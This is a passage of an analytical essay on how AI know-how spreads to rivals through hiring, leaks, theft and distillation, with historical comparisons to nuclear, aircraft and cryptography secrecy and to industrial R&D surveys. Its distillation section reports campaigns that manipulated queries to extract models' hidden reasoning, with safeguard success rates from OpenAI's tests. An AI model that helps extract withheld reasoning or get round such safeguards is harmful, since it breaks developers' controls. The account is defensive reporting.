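An algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long, and Toner notes that researchers often take such secrets with them in their heads when they change jobs. They also take tacit knowledge, including what failed. For R1, DeepSeek tried tree search and rewards for individual steps, then gave up on both. A new colleague who had seen both fail elsewhere could have warned the team in one sentence.

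Developers compete hard for these people. Meta hired heavily for its Superintelligence Labs, though in April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was still too early to judge the results. Epoch estimated that a junior research scientist earned around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power, the American salaries were still about twice as high. Researchers do move from richer companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but the pay gap probably draws at least as much know-how towards the companies that already lead. High salaries don't measure the value of the secrets alone, since employers also pay for ability and future ideas.

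California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses since 1872. Employers there cannot impose a one-year ban on joining a competitor, which would outlast most of the lags measured for reasoning models and agents. They also cannot rely on "inevitable disclosure", the doctrine that some people could not do a new job without using their old employer's secrets. Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the law firm defending OpenAI against xAI, pointed out that California does not recognise it. Trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential files or passing on confidential methods, but an employer has to show that someone did so.

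xAI tried to show it and failed. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, and its complaint pointed to eight former employees whom OpenAI had recruited, according to the Daily Journal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees, but it had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal secrets or that they used any at OpenAI.

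The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, and a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes xAI's allegation that OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood. On 15 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the case for good. She held that asking candidates about their past work is routine and is not grounds to infer that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and Li denies wrongdoing.

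The ruling is firmer evidence than either company's statements, but its scope is narrow. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Lin found only that xAI had not alleged enough to hold OpenAI responsible, and did not decide whether any know-how had reached OpenAI.

Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the court never addressed how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. Proving this would have been difficult because xAI would have needed OpenAI's code, internal messages or experiment records. OpenAI could also have answered that its researchers had found the method themselves or read about it in a paper. Few such transfers are likely to end in a court finding, even if they are common.

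### Press leaks

Unlike a hire, who brings know-how to one company, a press leak reaches every rival at once. SemiAnalysis's account of GPT-4, still the best-documented leak about a model's design, came out about four months after the model's release and eleven months after OpenAI finished pretraining it. The report on Astra's looped layers appeared shortly before Astra's release.

Both leaks mainly revealed design choices. Rivals still had to experiment to find out whether the leaks were right and how to make such designs work.

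### Theft

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. According to Toner, he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips, so the best-proven theft in the field mainly involved hardware, not training methods. The conviction does not establish that anyone built a working system with the information, because the law does not require proof of that.

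The best-known theft of algorithmic secrets is much less well documented. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which techniques the messages described or whether a rival used them. If the attacker found only discussions of ideas, a rival that received them would have learned roughly what a well-informed new hire could have told it.

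In a third case, in April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training datasets to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. The breach shows that a developer can lose valuable material through a supplier, however well it protects its own systems.

Toner does not describe any theft of a frontier model's weights, which she considers the most important thing to protect. A file of the weights would probably be several terabytes, so removing it unnoticed would be hard but not impossible. A thief would get the model's full abilities and could train it further, but would still have to work out how its developer made it.

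A thief has good reason to hide a success, and the victim may never notice the theft or may prefer not to announce it. Outsiders would then credit the rival's engineers with a surprisingly quick reproduction. Some of the reproduction lags in the known cases may therefore reflect undetected theft. The lags measure how long secrets lasted under the security of the time, which may be shorter than the time honest rivals would have needed.

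### The distillation campaigns

A rival can distil a closed model with only a customer's access, without hiring the developer's staff or breaking into its systems. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from copying without permission.

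The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and said the companies had gone through resellers.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | What the requests were for |
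|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. If this is right, a follower that distils can start learning from a new release almost at once, and most of its delay comes from collecting answers and training. But it cannot start before the release, so distillation does not shorten a developer's internal lead.

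None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. This does not mean the accusations are true, but outsiders have only one side's account.

The volumes are the most credible of Anthropic's claims, because the company can count accounts and requests in its own logs. Identifying the companies behind the requests took some inference. Anthropic says that it had "high confidence", based on network addresses, details of the requests and reports from industry partners, and that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It described this evidence but did not publish it.

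Anthropic's weakest claim is that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. To know this, it would need to know how its rivals trained their models and how well they would have done without those capabilities. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because the same post uses it to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which would hold those rivals back. By July, pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted American officials to threaten Chinese companies with sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

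Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies but that its importance was unclear from public information. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so quickly, and warned against policy that assumes their progress rests solely on theft. She relied on the accusing companies' own reports for the volume of distillation, so her testimony does not independently confirm their figures. Her judgement of its importance carries more weight, because she was not defending a product and was arguing against the simplest version of the accusers' case. She also described the alleged conduct as a breach of the companies' terms of service, but said only that recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

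Outsiders can roughly test whether one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing which words and phrases the models overuse and drawing a family tree from the similarities. Epoch AI says such a tree could suggest that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's. Models can also sound alike because they learn from the same web pages, many of which other models wrote.

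OpenAI made more specific accusations on 30 September, when its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The operators had manipulated requests so that the models reproduced what they should have withheld, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that it offered no hard evidence. OpenAI first saw activity in the first week of July, about two weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Even if the attribution is correct, the campaign can hardly explain K3's performance, although it could have helped with K3.1 Pro in November.

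OpenAI published a broader account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), the company had detected several campaigns that year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

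On these figures, an attacker would need about 270 times as many attempts for each success of the first kind and 25 times as many for each of the second. That would make copying much more expensive, if real attackers succeed no more often than the attempts in OpenAI's tests. The number of blocked accounts measures enforcement, and one person can open many accounts, so it doesn't show how much reasoning got out or how much any rival gained.

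### How much distillation helps

The clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models and published the results. Epoch AI collected the scores for the models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
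| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smaller models kept most of R1's score on the easier MATH problems but lost much more on AIME and GPQA. The 14-billion-parameter model was still within about ten points of R1 in competition mathematics. In contrast, the ChatGPT imitations that Gudibande and colleagues tested in 2023 had mostly picked up its style. DeepSeek's distilled models started from much better pretrained models and learned from long worked solutions rather than ordinary conversations.

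A follower might prefer training on a rival model's outputs to applying the rival's technique from scratch, because at the one size compared here, it worked far better. DeepSeek reached 47% on AIME by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, and the DAPO team reached 50%. Training the same model on R1's outputs gave 72.6%.

The copying took little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens. One pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining that model on Alibaba's 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 4,000 times as much and slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation replaced most of the training needed to teach the model to reason, but someone still had to pretrain a strong model first.

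Epoch AI states in a footnote that the student models learned from R1's full probabilities for each token, which customers of a closed service don't normally get. But DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, so the results are more relevant to outside copiers than the footnote implies. Conditions were still favourable for copying, because R1's reasoning was fully visible. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning partly because showing it would help copiers, and its internal study supports the decision. According to webindia123, students trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students trained on summaries, and the advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning.

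Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, but the evidence is patchy. Results from models distilled from R1 suggest savings of several times on GPQA and of multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, which are too inconsistent to support a general figure. Epoch AI adds two broader examples. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The savings in these examples are in tokens and parameters, not compute, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use,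 and the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tülu 3*, suggested a figure of about 10,000 tokens for each alleged exchange with Claude. By that guess, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total would be more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, while DeepSeek's would be less than half that amount. Lambert thought that data on MiniMax's scale (he assumed 100 billion tokens) could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On volume alone, the accusation matters much more for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's requests, so they can't be matched to a particular model.

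### What copied outputs leave out

Suppose a follower has collected 100,000 recordings of a closed agent finishing office tasks. Fine-tuning on them makes the follower's model more likely to take the same actions in the same situations. But the model will sometimes make a mistake that the closed agent never made and reach a screen that appears in none of the recordings. It has to practise the tasks itself to learn how to recover from its own errors.

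A recording can't serve as a practice environment because it contains only the responses to the actions that were taken. The follower also needs the infrastructure to run thousands of attempts at once. If its model makes 16 attempts at each of 20,000 tasks, with 50 steps per attempt, one round of practice takes 16 million steps. That is more than all the exchanges MiniMax allegedly had with Claude, and the follower's own model and machines have to produce every step. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, therefore expects developers with little compute to need their own environments and their own reinforcement learning even if they distil.

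A closed model can still help with two other parts, the tasks and the grading. Anthropic says that some distillers try to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. This is useful where no program can check the result, but grading every attempt takes many requests. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to grade groups of 16 answers, one answer at a time, it could have covered about 9,400 questions once. It could have graded more answers by training its own reward model on Claude's grades, but it would then have had to stop the model it was training from exploiting the reward model's errors, a problem it had already encountered while training R1.

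## Nuclear and military secrets as precedent

Governments have guarded some technical secrets far more strictly than any AI company does, with censorship, security clearances and long prison sentences. Rivals often developed the same technology within a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after. Historians have since studied archives on both sides and can estimate how much time the Soviet Union saved by stealing secrets, which outsiders can't yet do for AI developers.

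### The physicists' silence

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, energy is released. If fission also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the reaction keeps itself going. Physicists heard about fission in early 1939, and anyone interested in reactors or bombs next needed to know how many neutrons it releases.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep Germany from learning how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the attempt failed. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the head of a group in Paris, that they might have to hold back results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" but agreed in March to delay publication. Physicists in Britain and Washington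 promised to cooperate. Joliot's group published anyway. Its members doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, feared losing credit and funding to those that didn't, and thought a bomb was many years away.

Physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all reached the next step without a leak. According to Weart, between June 1939 and February 1940 they worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons, and none of them published this.

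American journals still printed important results in May and June 1940, including the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium. British scientists protested, and by the end of the year American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. By then they and their British colleagues were holding back three valuable findings: carbon could slow the neutrons in a reactor, a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and a factory could realistically separate the amount of uranium-235 needed for a uranium bomb.

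In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through Western journals for responses to his work on fission and found that papers on the subject had stopped appearing. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April. His inference was correct, but it may have changed little. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet intelligence had known about the West's bomb research since September 1941.

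### Why Germany gave up on graphite

Fermi's finding about carbon is the usual example of a secret that worked. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons, and concluded that it absorbs too many. Germany turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never got a reactor running. In the familiar account, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi would have exposed by publishing his figures.

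Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the measurements and disagree. Bothe measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far neutrons spread through the graphite before it absorbs them, and calculated the absorption from

σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

N is the number of atoms per unit volume. The cross sections σₐ and σₛ are the effective target areas an atom presents for absorbing and scattering a neutron, respectively. Bothe and Fermi both used too low a value for σₛ. With the modern value, Bothe's result falls from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns, still far above the 4.1 of Fermi's best graphite and the 3.2 of pure carbon.

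Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million, compared with 1.4 in the best American graphite. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite available to him was unusable.

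If so, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figures that pure enough carbon works, but they would still have had to find some, and the figures might have prompted them to look. A manager at the manufacturer, Siemens, claimed after the war that it could have delivered a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

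### What the spies saved

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. On 11 August, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved the release, partly because a single report would show thousands of former employees what they could talk about. He thought only the most technical secrets were worth keeping. Critics replied that a general outline would save a rival much time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were more right than wrong because Soviet engineers used the report as a textbook and a checklist of problems to solve.

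Soviet spies filled in much of what the report left out. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the implosion design for the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction can grow in it. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not American disinformation. They had it copied and tested the copy on 29 August 1949.

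American officials had expected the Soviets to take longer to build an atomic bomb. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, the intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date, Groves estimated 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never succeed.

Estimates of the time the spies saved range from nothing to about three years. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language history of the Soviet programme, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. On that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come five and a half to seven and a half years after the first American one, instead of four. Gordin considers it an open question whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it "saved much uncertainty". Yuli Khariton, who led the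 design of the Soviet bomb, said the material from Fuchs did not substantially reduce the experimental work.

Khariton had an obvious reason to stress his own team's work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that checking a design should be easier than inventing one, which seems right, but it also calls Holloway's dates a subjective guess. A saving of one to three years is plausible, though the Soviet Union still needed four years of work after one of the best-documented thefts of a technical secret.

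### Is the main secret that it can be done?

One view of this record is that the Americans gave away their most valuable secret at Hiroshima. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a study written with Graham Spinardi, notes that before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb justified committing resources on the American scale. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Later tests had similar effects. Britain's 1952 test weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb.

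The hydrogen bomb gives some support to this view. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller proposed a two-stage design, in which a fission explosion compresses and heats separate fusion fuel. The United States tested it in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own version in November 1955. (A Soviet test in 1953 had used a simpler one-stage design.) Fuchs can't have supplied the two-stage idea, because the British had arrested him a year before Teller and Ulam proposed it.

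| Country | From full programme to first atomic test | First atomic test | First two-stage hydrogen test | Time between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3 years | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 years |
| Soviet Union | about 4 years | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 years |
| Britain | about 5 years | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 years |
| France | 5 to 6 years | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 years |
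| China | about 9 years | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 years |

Three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had. Doubts about feasibility had delayed the American program, so knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible may have helped them. But they also had newer physics and better computers, and France took longer than the United States despite having the same knowledge. All four also took longer than the United States to build their first atomic bomb, although they were just as sure that it would work.

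In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name came from the question of which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records the U.S. government has declassified about the experiment. The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden joined later. They could use only open literature and unclassified technical help, including the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

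The team could have designed the simpler type of uranium bomb used at Hiroshima much sooner. It chose plutonium implosion because the design gave higher yields and was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The project was planned for one year but took three, with about three person-years of work in total. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". The laboratory judged that the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima, though the designers learned this only after their final briefing. The design was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

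The result covers only the design. Nobody cast the explosives or machined any plutonium, and the team estimated that a reactor and processing plants for making the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. James Frank, who supervised the experiment, put the designers in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and did not think that just any three would have succeeded. The designers also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

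### Tacit knowledge and industrial capacity

MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on the work the Nth Country designers didn't have to do. They argue that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, and that each new programme has had to reinvent much of it. Their best example is Britain, which tried to copy the American plutonium bomb with the help of scientists who had worked on the original. In 1944 planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all British atomic research. By 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone. The staff couldn't stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The bomb took five years, and its design ended up different from the American one.

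Iraq's programme, which inspectors examined after the 1991 Gulf War, suggests that money can't replace this kind of skill. Iraq had collected the open literature and bought computer programs, furnaces and high-speed cameras, but had too few skilled people. After some 15 years it had at least five designs on paper but had finished none of them. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 also contributed to the delay.

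MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the main weakness in this evidence, which is that nearly every programme had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long design and assembly alone would have taken. They also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories, many of whom opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to say that computer models could not replace experience.

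Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when Livermore opened in 1952, its designers could read everything that Los Alamos, the original weapons laboratory, had written down, yet their first two tests failed. These failures are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than they seem, because the designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but rarely stops it.

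Modern aircraft may be harder to copy. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Germany had a battleship comparable to Britain's HMS Dreadnought in 1909, less than three years after the Dreadnought entered service. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 11 years after the American F-22, even though China had the help of foreign investment and extensive industrial and cyber espionage.

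Stolen plans can leave out knowledge that a rival needs. Writing in War on the Rocks, Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote a former US defence secretary, Ashton Carter, and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The two researchers give the example of jet engines in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*. An engine can fail because of slight impurities in a turbine blade or small variations in the width of its cooling holes, and a plan may not describe how to avoid these flaws. China had been working on such engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in ten years, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

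The J-20's later history fits their argument less well. In *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science*, Cheung (2011) expected the aircraft to enter service in another five to ten years, and it took about six. By 2026 China had more than 300 of them, according to the National Security Journal. These numbers show that a determined follower can build the industry it lacks in a decade or two, but they are little evidence of how the J-20's stealth or engines compare with the F-22's.

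### Two secrets in cryptography

Cryptography shows what happens when the secret is only an idea. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA. The recipient publishes a number n, the product of two large primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can then encrypt a message m as

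c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The recipient recovers the message with a private exponent d:

m = cᵈ mod n

With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Only someone who knows the prime factors of n (here 3 and 11) can easily find d, and finding those factors was thought to be impractical for very large numbers. A rival who learned this method would need no factory and very little practice to use it.

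IBM kept secret a way of attacking codes called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, looks for differences that appear unusually often in the results, and uses them to work out the key. IBM's researchers knew the method by 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist it. The US government published all of DES, but after talks with the National Security Agency, IBM did not explain why it had chosen the cipher's lookup tables. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. It broke several other ciphers easily but needed about 140 trillion chosen messages against DES. IBM confirmed in 1994 that this resistance was deliberate.

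| Idea | Known in secret | Published by others | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | almost 7 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson (GCHQ), January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | almost 3 years |
| The RSA method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 3½ years |
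| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

The academics who reinvented GCHQ's methods did not know that the agency had found them first, and it revealed its work only in 1997. These lags therefore show how long independent discovery took without a product, leak or rumour to help. They are much longer than the 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that hints from a launch save a lot of time. But there were also far fewer cryptographers in the 1970s than there are AI researchers now, which may explain part of the difference.

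It is harder to explain why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years, since anyone could study DES. Outsiders had the finished design but not the reasoning behind it, much as people who download an open-weight model can see its structure but not the experiments that led to it. A developer could perhaps keep a training method secret for a long time if it leaves few traces in the product.

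### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses the nuclear case as a guide to AI and argues that spying would matter most if progress depended on abstract ideas, which are easy to pass on, and less if progress came mainly from making models bigger. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy quoted in the essay, is much more doubtful about applying the precedent to other sciences. Wellerstein thinks secrecy might suit a field if its findings are unlikely to be discovered independently, could do great harm relative to their benefits, and can be controlled effectively. AI fits the first condition poorly because there are many cases of researchers doing the same work in parallel. This weakens the case for guarding AI methods like weapons secrets.

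The Western Allies tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and the Soviet Union's poorer ore would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build. The stolen plutonium bomb design offered a way around the shortage. Methods that save compute can similarly help a developer with few chips, as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models did. But unlike a bomb, which needs a minimum amount of plutonium, a model can still be trained with half the compute, though it will be somewhat weaker. Mertens and colleagues estimate that halving compute would lower a benchmark score of 50% to about 44%. Developers can also buy or rent chips, which was never possible with plutonium.

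AI products reveal much more to rivals than bomb tests did. An AI developer can buy access to a rival's model, query it roughly a million times to see how it behaves, and train on the answers. The Soviet Union had no such access to American bombs in 1949. AI developers can also retry sooner after their own mistakes. DeepSeek's main training run for R1-Zero took about eight days, and a team that can try again the next week builds up tacit knowledge much faster than one that has to wait for a nuclear test. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer.

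The comparison with fighter aircraft has a similar limit. A 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine plane, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), but a language model that gets a few more answers wrong than its rival is still worth using. Very large training runs are more like engines, because a small fault can ruin weeks of work, so tacit knowledge may protect a leading AI developer best there.

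AI secrets spread most easily through people, whereas few people passed on nuclear secrets. Fewer than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, and they risked prison or execution. After the Cold War, many governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, but Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* suggests that states seeking nuclear weapons found their experts elsewhere. Dennis mentions one apparent exception, a former Soviet scientist who seems to have taught Iranian engineers about detonators. An AI researcher, by contrast, can legally join a competitor within a month for a higher salary and bring years of practice.

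## What a technical lead is worth: industry surveys, models and arguments

In how they protect know-how, ordinary companies resemble AI developers more closely than weapons programmes do. Most can't rely on security clearances or the threat of prison, and their rivals can buy their products and hire their staff. Economists have surveyed companies about imitation since the 1980s and found that details usually leak within a year or so, yet many companies still consider secrecy worthwhile. For an AI developer, the value of a few months' secrecy depends mainly on how fast the whole field is moving.

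### How soon rivals learn, and what copying costs

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that one of these companies had decided to develop something new, and learned within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail.

A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner that measured the cost and time of imitation for 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, legal imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, counting from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's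 time or more time than the innovator. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialised experience that its patents did not disclose. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so for those the team relied on the innovators' estimates.

An early leak can matter a great deal. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and a rival needs 70% of that time, or 25 months. A rival who starts at the launch finishes 25 months behind. One who hears of the project after 15 months and starts then finishes only four months behind. (This is a little generous to the rival, who could not yet examine the finished product.)

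DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview. That is at most 43% of the ten months or more that OpenAI had spent on Q* and o1, which is fast by Mansfield's standards. But DeepSeek already had something to build on when o1-preview was announced, so it was more like the rival with a head start.

### What companies rely on

In two large surveys, research managers reported how they protected their advances. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) describes the Yale survey, in which 650 executives in 130 lines of business rated each kind of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) describes the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, in which laboratories reported the share of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected.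 The paper analyses about 1,100 of the 1,478 responses.

| Protection | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products (%) | Carnegie Mellon, processes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51 | 51 |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53 | 38 |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35 | 23 |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43 | 31 |

The surveys' results for processes are more relevant to AI than their results for products, because a training method is a process and customers see only the resulting product. In the later survey, secrecy was clearly the best protection for processes. In semiconductors, secrecy protected 58% of process innovations and lead time protected 48%, though only 18 laboratories answered for that industry.

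Secrecy also seems to have become more important between the surveys. In the Yale survey, it was not among the top two protections for products in any of 33 comparable industries, but by 1994 it was in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues could not say why. One executive told them that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap".

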